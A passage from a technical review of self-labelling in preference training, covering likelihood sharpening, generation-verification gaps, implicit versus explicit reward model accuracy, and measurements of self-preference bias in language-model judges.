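The larger limitation is that the theorem defines success by the probability of the policy's own most likely response, regardless of whether that response is any good. Raising probabilities to a positive power doesn't change their order, so in the ideal case the most likely response is the same after training as before. A model whose most likely reply was an apology for not being able to help would satisfy the guarantee by apologising every time. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds don't aim at an external preference, and describes them as making the model internally consistent. In the theorem,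 "poor initialisation" means that the initial model spreads its probability too thinly, so the guarantee doesn't imply that training will correct a model that is confidently wrong.

### Are likelier responses better?

Whether sharpening improves quality therefore depends on the task and the model. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models, including Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, on school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and university science questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. For every combination of model and task, choosing the most likely response was more accurate than choosing one at random. Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in each combination they examined.

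Greedy decoding was a harder baseline to beat. With this method, every model beat it on at least one task, and at least one model beat it on every task, but some combinations of model and task did worse than greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues found two reasons. When a model was weak at the task, as Llama-3.2-3B sometimes was, likelihood was a poor guide to quality. In other cases, the most likely responses were short ones that left out the working, which made GPT-3.5 worse at school mathematics.

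Two other scores, the average log-probability per token and a majority vote, generally gave larger gains. A majority vote picks the final answer that the most responses reach. It adds up the probability of every solution with the same answer, so a correct answer isn't penalized for having many ways to write the working. Suppose 500 different solutions to a problem each have a probability of 0.001 and all reach the right answer, while one stock reply with a probability of 0.05 is wrong. Raw likelihood selects the stock reply, but a vote favors the right answer by ten to one because its solutions have a total probability of 0.5.

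They then built the sharpening into the models by fine-tuning them on the most likely of 50 responses to each question. The table shows the relative improvement in accuracy (%) over the original model's greedy decoding, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Task | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2 ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K (school problems) | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
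| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic puzzles) | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9 ± 5.6 |

These figures are optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose combinations that had done well in the first experiment and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They still show that a model can improve by training on its own most likely answers, with no labels in the training data. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than DPO, and all the tasks had answers that were either right or wrong. For open-ended requests, the closest evidence is SPA's comparison of labellers, in which raw log-probability produced the smallest gain.

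He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the analysis to many rewards that models compute from their own confidence or from agreement among their answers. In their theory, all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, and the outcome depends on whether the model is initially more confident in correct answers. They limit the study to problems with checkable answers and leave out general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'.

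### When judging is easier than generating

A model can compute more than the likelihood of its own responses. A common argument for self-improvement is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If a policy solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts, 50 attempts will include at least one correct solution 99 percent of the time. If the policy could reliably recognise correct solutions, choosing from those 50 attempts would raise its success rate from 10 to 99 percent. DPO or fine-tuning could then teach it to give those solutions on the first attempt.

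Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this argument into a measurement. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of a policy's responses, and let $v(x,y)$ be a weight based on the model's own assessment of a response, such as 1 for those it accepts and 0 for those it rejects. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from reweighting the responses:

$$\mathrm{gap} = J(\pi_v) - J(\pi), \qquad \pi_v(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)$$

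The definition also applies to the implicit reward, with $v = w$. Suppose only one response in the three-response example is correct. If it is the second, one round of self-labelling after seed training raises accuracy from 0.46 to 0.63, a gap of 0.17. If it is the first, accuracy drops from 0.38 to 0.26, a gap of −0.12. Song and colleagues list three requirements for self-improvement: the responses must differ in quality, the assessment must be informative, and training must reproduce the reweighted distribution faithfully.

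They measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They took 128 responses to each question and had the model assess each one by giving a score with reasoning, a yes-or-no verdict with reasoning, or a probability that the response was correct. They also ran knockout tournaments between responses.

A task that is easier to check than to solve in theory didn't necessarily show a gap in practice. Sudoku is the standard example of such a task, since solving a large puzzle is much harder than checking a finished grid. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on small four-by-four puzzles, in percentage points.

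| Model size | Puzzles solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8 | +17.0 |

On sudoku, the largest model roughly tripled its accuracy by filtering its own answers, and the others gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't follow the rules well enough to check a grid, even though a computer program can do so easily. The models improved more easily at mathematics, perhaps because their training data had more examples of people checking mathematics than sudoku.

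On trivia questions, the gap was less than 1 point for all four Qwen-2 models, though the largest answered 41 percent of the questions correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check an answer against, so DPO on self-labelled pairs should do little to improve factual knowledge, even in a large model.

In mathematics, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap, although one experiment using the probability that a response is correct found a gap of 3.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2. For the more stable kinds of assessment, the gap grew with pre-training compute when measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to find. A policy that improves at both generating and judging may therefore gain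 less than its better judgement alone would suggest.

Different assessments by the same model also agreed surprisingly little, so combining them helped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, filtering by the probability of correctness gave a gap of 5.3 points, filtering by a written score gave 2.8, and keeping only the responses that passed both filters gave 7.7. Because no single signal captures all the information a model has about its responses, a policy that has stopped improving with one labeller may still improve with another.

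The gap shrinks as the policy trains. Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap was close to zero after two or three rounds. Larger models didn't take noticeably more rounds to get there. With the probability of correctness as the score, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap closed in one round. We should expect this from the covariance formula, because a policy that has concentrated on the responses its labeller scores highly has little variation left to select from.

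Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to judgement. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more than their gaps allowed. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting, since training had taught the models to put their answers where the grading program could read them. Measuring the gap before training helps separate this effect from gains due to selecting better responses, while comparing win rates before and after DPO can't.

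## Does an implicit reward rank responses as well as a trained reward model?

Labelling with the implicit reward (β times the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response) helps only if that reward usually puts the better response first. Ranking accuracy measures how often it does. Take a set $S$ of preference pairs that played no part in training, each with a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The accuracy of a reward $r$ is

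$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

A correct ordering counts as one and a tie as one half, so guessing gives 50 percent.

Each wrong label trains the policy towards the worse response. If the reference is the policy from the start of the round, every pair has the same weight in the first update, so a wrong label roughly cancels a right one on a similar pair. 100 pairs then have the net effect of 50 correct labels at 75 percent accuracy and 30 at 65 percent, so ten points of accuracy can give two-thirds more signal from the same responses. This applies only to random errors, since consistent errors don't cancel.

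### Two rewards from the same network

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) left open how well DPO would handle unfamiliar text compared with an explicit reward function, though their early results looked encouraging. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

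On the dataset they were trained on, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52 percent of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90 percent. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward was 3 percent less accurate on average and 7 percent less accurate at worst. It was also less accurate in a test that came close to the conditions of online DPO. For that test, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but collected new responses from Llama-3-8B models, one of which had been through iterative DPO, and used GPT-4 to label them.

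Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss for both types, and both learned to rank more than 99 percent of the training pairs correctly.

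The test sets had 200 pairs each. For three of them, GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback test responses, once in English with as few of the original words as possible, once in French and once in Spanish. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The other test sets covered mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

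| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

On ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit reward was more accurate for every model in every run. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the table supports this only in part. The gap was already 10.6 points on the ordinary pairs. Paraphrasing lowered each reward's accuracy by about 6.5 points, leaving the gap unchanged, and translation narrowed it. However, the implicit reward started closer to chance, so paraphrasing removed nearly half of its advantage over guessing, compared with about a quarter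 of the explicit reward's. Razin and colleagues also argue that even the ordinary test pairs involve a mild change of wording, since they resemble the training pairs in structure but use different words.

It's less clear why Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data. They made only one or two passes over their training pairs, whereas Razin and colleagues made five passes over a small set. Repeated training on so few pairs may have made the implicit reward more likely to memorise particular phrases.

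### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers. To predict the next token, it compares that representation with a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. An explicit reward model instead reads the whole response and scores it with a weighted sum of the final representation, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $u$ is the list of weights that training adjusts.

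Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For the explicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

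where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight, larger for pairs that the reward gets wrong. A response gains reward if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Since representations largely encode meaning, it can gain without sharing a single word with the winner.

The implicit reward depends on the token weights instead. Suppose all responses are one token long and "yes" beats "no" in the training pairs. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, and the sum that normalises them cancels in that difference. A training step therefore changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". If a test pair contains "sure" and "never", the ratio of their probabilities is still the reference model's, because neither token's weights have changed. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and the accuracy is 50 percent however long training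 continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for all one-token responses missing from the training data. They also prove that the explicit reward can rank such responses correctly when the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer responses, an implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Its change depends on every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training responses:

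$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2 \sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{l}\rho^+_{kl}\,\langle \bar h_k, h^+_l\rangle - \sum_{l}\rho^-_{kl}\,\langle \bar h_k, h^-_l\rangle\Big)$$

Here $\bar h_k$ is the representation just before token $k$ of the new response, and $h^+_l$ and $h^-_l$ are the representations just before token $l$ of the winner and the loser. The coefficient $\rho$ is positive when the two tokens are identical. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "yes" more likely after "A truthful reply is" makes "certainly" less likely there and in similar contexts. A response with the same meaning as the winner can therefore lose reward because it uses different words.

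Razin and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The winning responses used four fixed phrases of agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the losing ones used four phrases of disagreement. After training on 80 prompts, both kinds of reward ranked these phrases perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then tested them on other phrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time. They trained all the networks' weights, so the effect doesn't depend on the assumption of fixed representations. But using only four phrases for each answer is an extreme case, and the 57.9 percent on paraphrased UltraFeedback responses is a better guide to ordinary data.

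Two other differences between the rewards did not matter much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern held when the reference model was removed from the implicit reward. It also held when the explicit reward was based on the representations of all the tokens instead of only the last.

Razin and colleagues also trained a third labeller on the same pairs. It rates a response by the probability the model gives to answering Yes when asked whether the response is correct. It scored 71.4 percent on UltraFeedback and 66.7 percent on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. A language model's output probabilities can therefore label responses fairly well if preference training teaches the model to give a verdict on the response.

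### Mathematics, code and other benchmarks

After training on general chat, the implicit reward matched the explicit reward on RewardMATH and beat it by 8 points on code and 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to future work.

A second set of runs casts doubt on whether the implicit reward judges mathematics better. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both rewards scored 97 percent on unseen pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward scored 98.8 percent and the implicit reward 51.5 percent, 22 points below the 73.7 percent it scored after training on chat. That higher score may have come from some feature of the pairs that chat training happened to favour. On code, the implicit reward again scored higher than the explicit reward, 74.0 percent to 60.4 percent.

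Explicit reward models do better than implicit ones on general benchmarks. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite the top entries on the RewardBench leaderboard as further support for Lin and colleagues' findings.

More recently, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used the raw log-probabilities of 14 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters to rank responses. Their general test, ContextualJudgeBench, covers questions about supplied documents, and the better response may be the one that declines to answer because the documents don't contain the information. The models did only marginally better than chance and mostly favoured the shorter response. DPO on pairs of this kind improved the rankings. On their own legal test, scored by log-probability per token, the best mixture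 of training pairs raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points.

These scores leave out the reference model, so they are not implicit rewards. Still, they suggest that a model's likelihoods contain little information about this kind of quality until preference training adds it. The gain from training was much larger when the two responses in each training pair were similar in length.

### Does the implicit reward suffer from having to generate?

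The network that computes an implicit reward is also the policy. Raising a response's reward means making the policy more likely to write it, so it seems the network must learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. If writing is harder than recognising, an implicit reward should need more data than an explicit one to reach the same accuracy.

Swamy and colleagues developed a version of this argument to explain why online training beats offline training. They first proved that if reward models and policies can express the same functions and training always finds the exact optimum, then fitting a reward model and training a policy against it gives the same result as running DPO on the original pairs. But when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, the two-stage method did better, even though both methods used the DPO loss, the same starting model, the same human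 labels and the same number of updates. A reward model trained on exactly the pairs that a DPO policy had already seen could improve that policy further.

Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. The reward model learns a simple rule from the labels, and the second stage then searches only for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to find the policy directly. Each token's probability has to reflect everything that might follow it, so it is harder to learn than a score for a finished text.

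Several results from Swamy and colleagues fit the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Explicit rewards ranked unseen pairs more accurately than implicit rewards did, and were also better at picking the best of many samples. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked about as well as larger ones, which suggests that recognising a good summary is simple. Swamy and colleagues then changed the task so that writing would be no harder than judging. When summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point. When the score was ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the right order, online training brought no improvement.

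Those last two results may also fit the wording explanation. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so a labeller that relies on particular words should lose little by doing so. There are also few ways to reword a two-word summary.

Razin and colleagues object that a network can learn to rank responses without learning to write them. Suppose an implicit reward has to score every correct response above every incorrect one by at least a margin $\delta$. They show that it can do this even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly satisfies

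$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\leq\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the factor on the right is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy can rank every pair correctly and still produce one only about once in 7 billion attempts.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The winning response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the losing response listed them in an order that didn't. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B on 1,000 of these pairs. On 200 new networks, the implicit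 reward ranked 99.3 percent of the pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0 percent. The implicit reward's policy also generated one route for each training and test network, and none was correct.

The test may have been fairly easy. If the losing routes were random, only about four of their ten steps would have followed an existing connection, so a rough count of valid steps would have been enough to tell them from the winning routes. Even so, the policy learned to rank routes though it still couldn't write one, so trouble generating routes can't by itself explain poor ranking. The result also fits the explanation based on wording, because the test routes used the same ten numbers as the training routes.

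Swamy and colleagues mainly want to explain why one training method produces better policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may contribute to this, but they object to using it to explain an implicit reward's low accuracy. One synthetic task can't rule out that the difficulty of generating slows learning on real text, but for ranking accuracy, the explanation based on wording has more direct evidence.

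### DICE's test on the policy's own responses

The main evidence in favour of implicit rewards comes from DICE, the self-labelling method that raised win rates for two DPO-trained models. Chen and colleagues compared three labellers' choices with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of responses from their Zephyr policy. Two of the labellers started from the same Mistral-7B model and were trained on the same roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

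| Labeller | Preference pairs in training | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | About 60,000 | 69.8% |
| Explicit reward model, same data | About 60,000 | 62.4% |
| Explicit reward model, more data | 555,000 | 65.6% |

The implicit reward ranked 37 more of the 500 pairs correctly than the model with equal data, a larger lead than chance would usually produce. It ranked only 21 more correctly than the larger model. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so this smaller lead could easily be chance unless the two labellers made mostly the same mistakes.

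A bigger concern is that the pairs favour the implicit reward, which was used to select them. Chen and colleagues drew them from DICE's first-round training set, which DICE built by pairing the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards out of 16, after a length penalty. Suppose two labellers are equally good, and each adds an independent error as large as the real variation in quality. On random pairs, both are right 75 percent of the time. On pairs that one of them has selected as the highest and lowest of 16, that labeller is right about 99 percent of the time and the other about 92 percent. Selection alone can therefore produce a lead of 7 points, about what Chen and colleagues found over the model with equal data.

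By the same calculation, if we ignore the length penalty and assume normally distributed scores, a labeller that agrees with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of such extreme pairs would agree on only about 57 percent of random ones. SPA labels two random responses to each prompt, so it faces the harder task. The 57 percent estimate is also not far from Tang and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards ranked fresh responses no better than chance.

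GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge of quality. GPT-4, a closely related model, labelled UltraFeedback, so the two labellers trained on UltraFeedback learned from preferences that were probably similar to GPT-4o's. This may have put the reward model trained on 555,000 pairs at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two UltraFeedback labellers.

Chen and colleagues say that explicit reward models do better across a wider range of tasks when preference data is plentiful, and mention ArmoRM, which was trained on a million pairs. Developers can now also use newer models such as Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter model in Oh and colleagues' experiments. DICE's test included neither, so it supports only the narrow claim that, with equal data, an implicit reward may be a competitive labeller for its own policy's responses.

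Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model ranked a DPO policy's summaries significantly better than the policy's own implicit reward did, although both were trained on the same labels. The implicit reward still contained useful information, since summaries chosen with it won more often than unfiltered ones.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on training by running DPO on Gemma-2B with UltraFeedback, then continuing with two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. The first stage raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9 to 10.1 percent. After the iterative rounds, the win rate was 11.1 percent with the implicit reward as the labeller and 13.9 percent with an explicit reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The experiment used one small model, far weaker than those in the DICE experiments, but both labellers were trained on the same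 data and no outside judge helped choose the pairs.

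## Do models favour their own text, and does that distort self-labelling?

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own text more highly than the text's quality warrants. It is a risk when a model judges its own answers against another model's. In self-labelling, however, the policy usually compares only its own responses, so this bias would raise all their ratings equally. A bias towards familiar text is more likely to cause wrong labels, because some of a model's responses are more typical of it than others.

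Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weak model's 90 percent of the time, that could be good judgement. Researchers need an independent standard of quality, and their estimates of the bias depend heavily on which standard they choose.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each then compared its own summaries with those written by people and the other models, choosing either the better summary or the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries. When two models judge the same pair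 and each prefers its own summary, at least one of them must be wrong.

Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy with which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries above 90 percent. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also told the models who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

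Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured this with perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 8 equally likely tokens. Perplexity contains the same information as the average log-probability per token, so the response with the lowest perplexity also has the highest per-token score. In the worked example of likelihood scores, response A averages −2.00 per token and has a perplexity of 7.4, while B averages −2.38 and has a perplexity of 10.8.

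Wataoka and colleagues compared models' verdicts with human votes on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Of the six open models for which they could compute perplexity, four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the perplexity gap between answers was the same, whether the judge had written one of them made little difference for most of the six. Every model also assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to other models' text, so a general preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference.

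GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference of the eight judges Wataoka and colleagues tested, but they couldn't compute its perplexity. The size of its bias is also uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as the bias.

Errors in human votes can produce a similar bias score even when the model is unbiased. Suppose a model's answers really are better in 90 percent of pairs, people choose wrongly 10 percent of the time, and the model judges every pair correctly. The model will agree with 99 percent of the votes for its own answers but only 50 percent of the votes against them, which gives a bias score of 0.49. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of its pairs, so this effect may account for much of its score.

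### Comparing a judge with other judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the pooled verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the standard of quality. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the pooled verdicts give those answers. On 100 pairs, the pooled verdicts agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time.

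The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. As judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The pooled verdicts put that win rate at 54.5 percent, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without the correction, it would seem to favour them mildly, because Llama as judge gave them only 50.0 percent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes against the same Llama opponent. They found a DBG score of 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one, and concluded that larger models have less self-preference bias. But a small model could get such a high score just by judging badly. If it deserved to win 8 percent of the comparisons but picked winners at random, it would give itself a win rate of 50 percent and score 42.

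Wording seems to cause some of the measured bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one shared style, the DBG score of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both.

### Testing judges on other models' losing answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control to separate bias from poor judgement. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was the worse one, then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. If the judge chooses both losing answers equally often, it has shown no special preference for its own.

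They applied this test to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows how often several judges voted for a losing answer, in percent, and the difference in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

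| Judge | Task | Own losing answer | Another model's losing answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6 | 32.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 52.8 | 42.5 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH-500 | 28.3 | 30.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

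The smallest Qwen model judged almost at random, which supports the suspicion that its high DBG score reflected bad judging. The excess that remains after the control tends to grow with model size in the Qwen family. Larger models can still have low DBG scores because DBG averages over all comparisons, and a strong model has fewer losing answers to favour. The 72-billion-parameter model got 50 of the MMLU questions wrong in this test, compared with 173 for the 3-billion-parameter one.

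GPT-4's result on summaries is the opposite of the original finding. GPT-4 chose its own losing summaries less often than other models' losing ones, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. The samples were small, at 59 and 104 losing summaries, and GPT-5 had decided which summaries lost.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6 percent to the judge's uncertainty on questions it had got wrong itself. As evidence, they found that the judges' votes were about equally uncertain for their own answers and the replacements. But the control removes anything that affects both losing answers alike, including a general preference for fluent, typical model text, so it can't rule out the kind of bias that Wataoka and colleagues describe.

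A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it would give that answer again, regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer. The results were similar but noisier, so a shared mistake probably doesn't explain the remaining excess. The judge's own wording could still explain it, since that wording is more predictable to the judge.

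### Human labels and control judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each judge, it calculated how much more often the judge favoured a related model's responses than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated control judges. In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model, the remaining excess was 5.2 to 11.0 points.

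Only two of the twelve combinations paired a judge with its own responses. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B rated its own 3.2 points too low. The other ten paired a judge with responses from another model in its family. Those results were also mixed, since GPT-4o-mini rated GPT-4's responses 7.0 points too low. The average overrating was largest for overall quality, at 5.7 points, and smallest for safety, at 1.7.

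The human labels contribute less to these figures than it first appears. If $J$, $C$ and $H$ are the rates at which the judge, the controls and people prefer a model's responses, the measure is

$$(J - H) - (C - H) = J - C$$

The human rate cancels out when all the judges rate the same pairs, although the pairs differed somewhat because some verdicts were invalid. Using one annotator per pair therefore does little harm, but the choice of controls matters a lot. Two of the six controls, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, gave valid verdicts only 63 and 73 percent of the time in the main test and were among the least accurate judges. Judges that are close to guessing underrate strong models, so some of the excess may come from related judges rating good responses more accurately than the controls did.

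Other statistical estimates also vary between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own text in Llama 3 8B. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found that three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were modestly lenient towards responses from their own families, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. Self-preference seems real in some judges, but it is usually much smaller than raw win rates suggest.

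### When one model writes every response

All of these studies compare a model's text with someone else's. In DICE, SPA and the self-rewarding loop, the policy writes both responses in each new pair. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a judge's score has three parts:

$$S(x,y) = q(x,y) + a\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge wrote } y] + \frac{f}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the response's quality, $a$ is a bonus for the judge's own text and $f$ is the strength of its liking for familiar text. For two responses that the policy wrote itself, the difference in score is

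$$S(x,y_1) - S(x,y_2) = q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + f\left(\frac{\log \pi(y_1 \mid x)}{|y_1|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_2 \mid x)}{|y_2|}\right)$$

The bonus $a$ has cancelled, so authorship can't affect the label, but the familiarity term remains. For example, a policy may begin most of its short stories with the same stock opening and occasionally write a more original one. If $f$ is large enough, the stock opening wins even when the original one is better, and DPO then makes it more common.

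How much this matters depends on the labeller. Raw likelihood ranks responses only by how familiar they are to the model. The implicit reward favours the stock opening only if earlier preference training made that opening more likely. This could happen because the labels rewarded the opening itself or because they rewarded something that happened to accompany it.

A prompted self-judge doesn't subtract a reference model's log-likelihoods, so a bias toward familiar text would affect its verdicts directly. However, those verdicts can't be equivalent to likelihoods, since Song and colleagues found surprisingly little agreement between different assessments by the same model.

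This argument rests on how the scores work. Wataoka and colleagues' results support it only indirectly, because their study compared answers from different models, and those answers may differ in many ways besides perplexity. A direct test would collect many responses from one policy to the same prompt, have people rate them, and check whether the policy prefers the more predictable of two responses that people rated equally.

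A model's labels could still be correct even if it strongly favoured familiar text. Huang and colleagues found that answers with higher likelihood were more often correct in mathematics and logic. The risk of wrong labels is greater for open-ended requests, where a good response can take many forms and the most typical one may not be the best.

### Pairs with more than one author

Authorship matters again when a developer adds responses from people or other models and has the policy rank them all. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from a relevant earlier experiment. Five language models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and each model then chose between a person's description and a model's.

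Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time. To test whether models preferred their own text, Żatuchin adjusted for how attractive each writer's text was to all the judges and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. The estimated preference for their own text that remained was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more.

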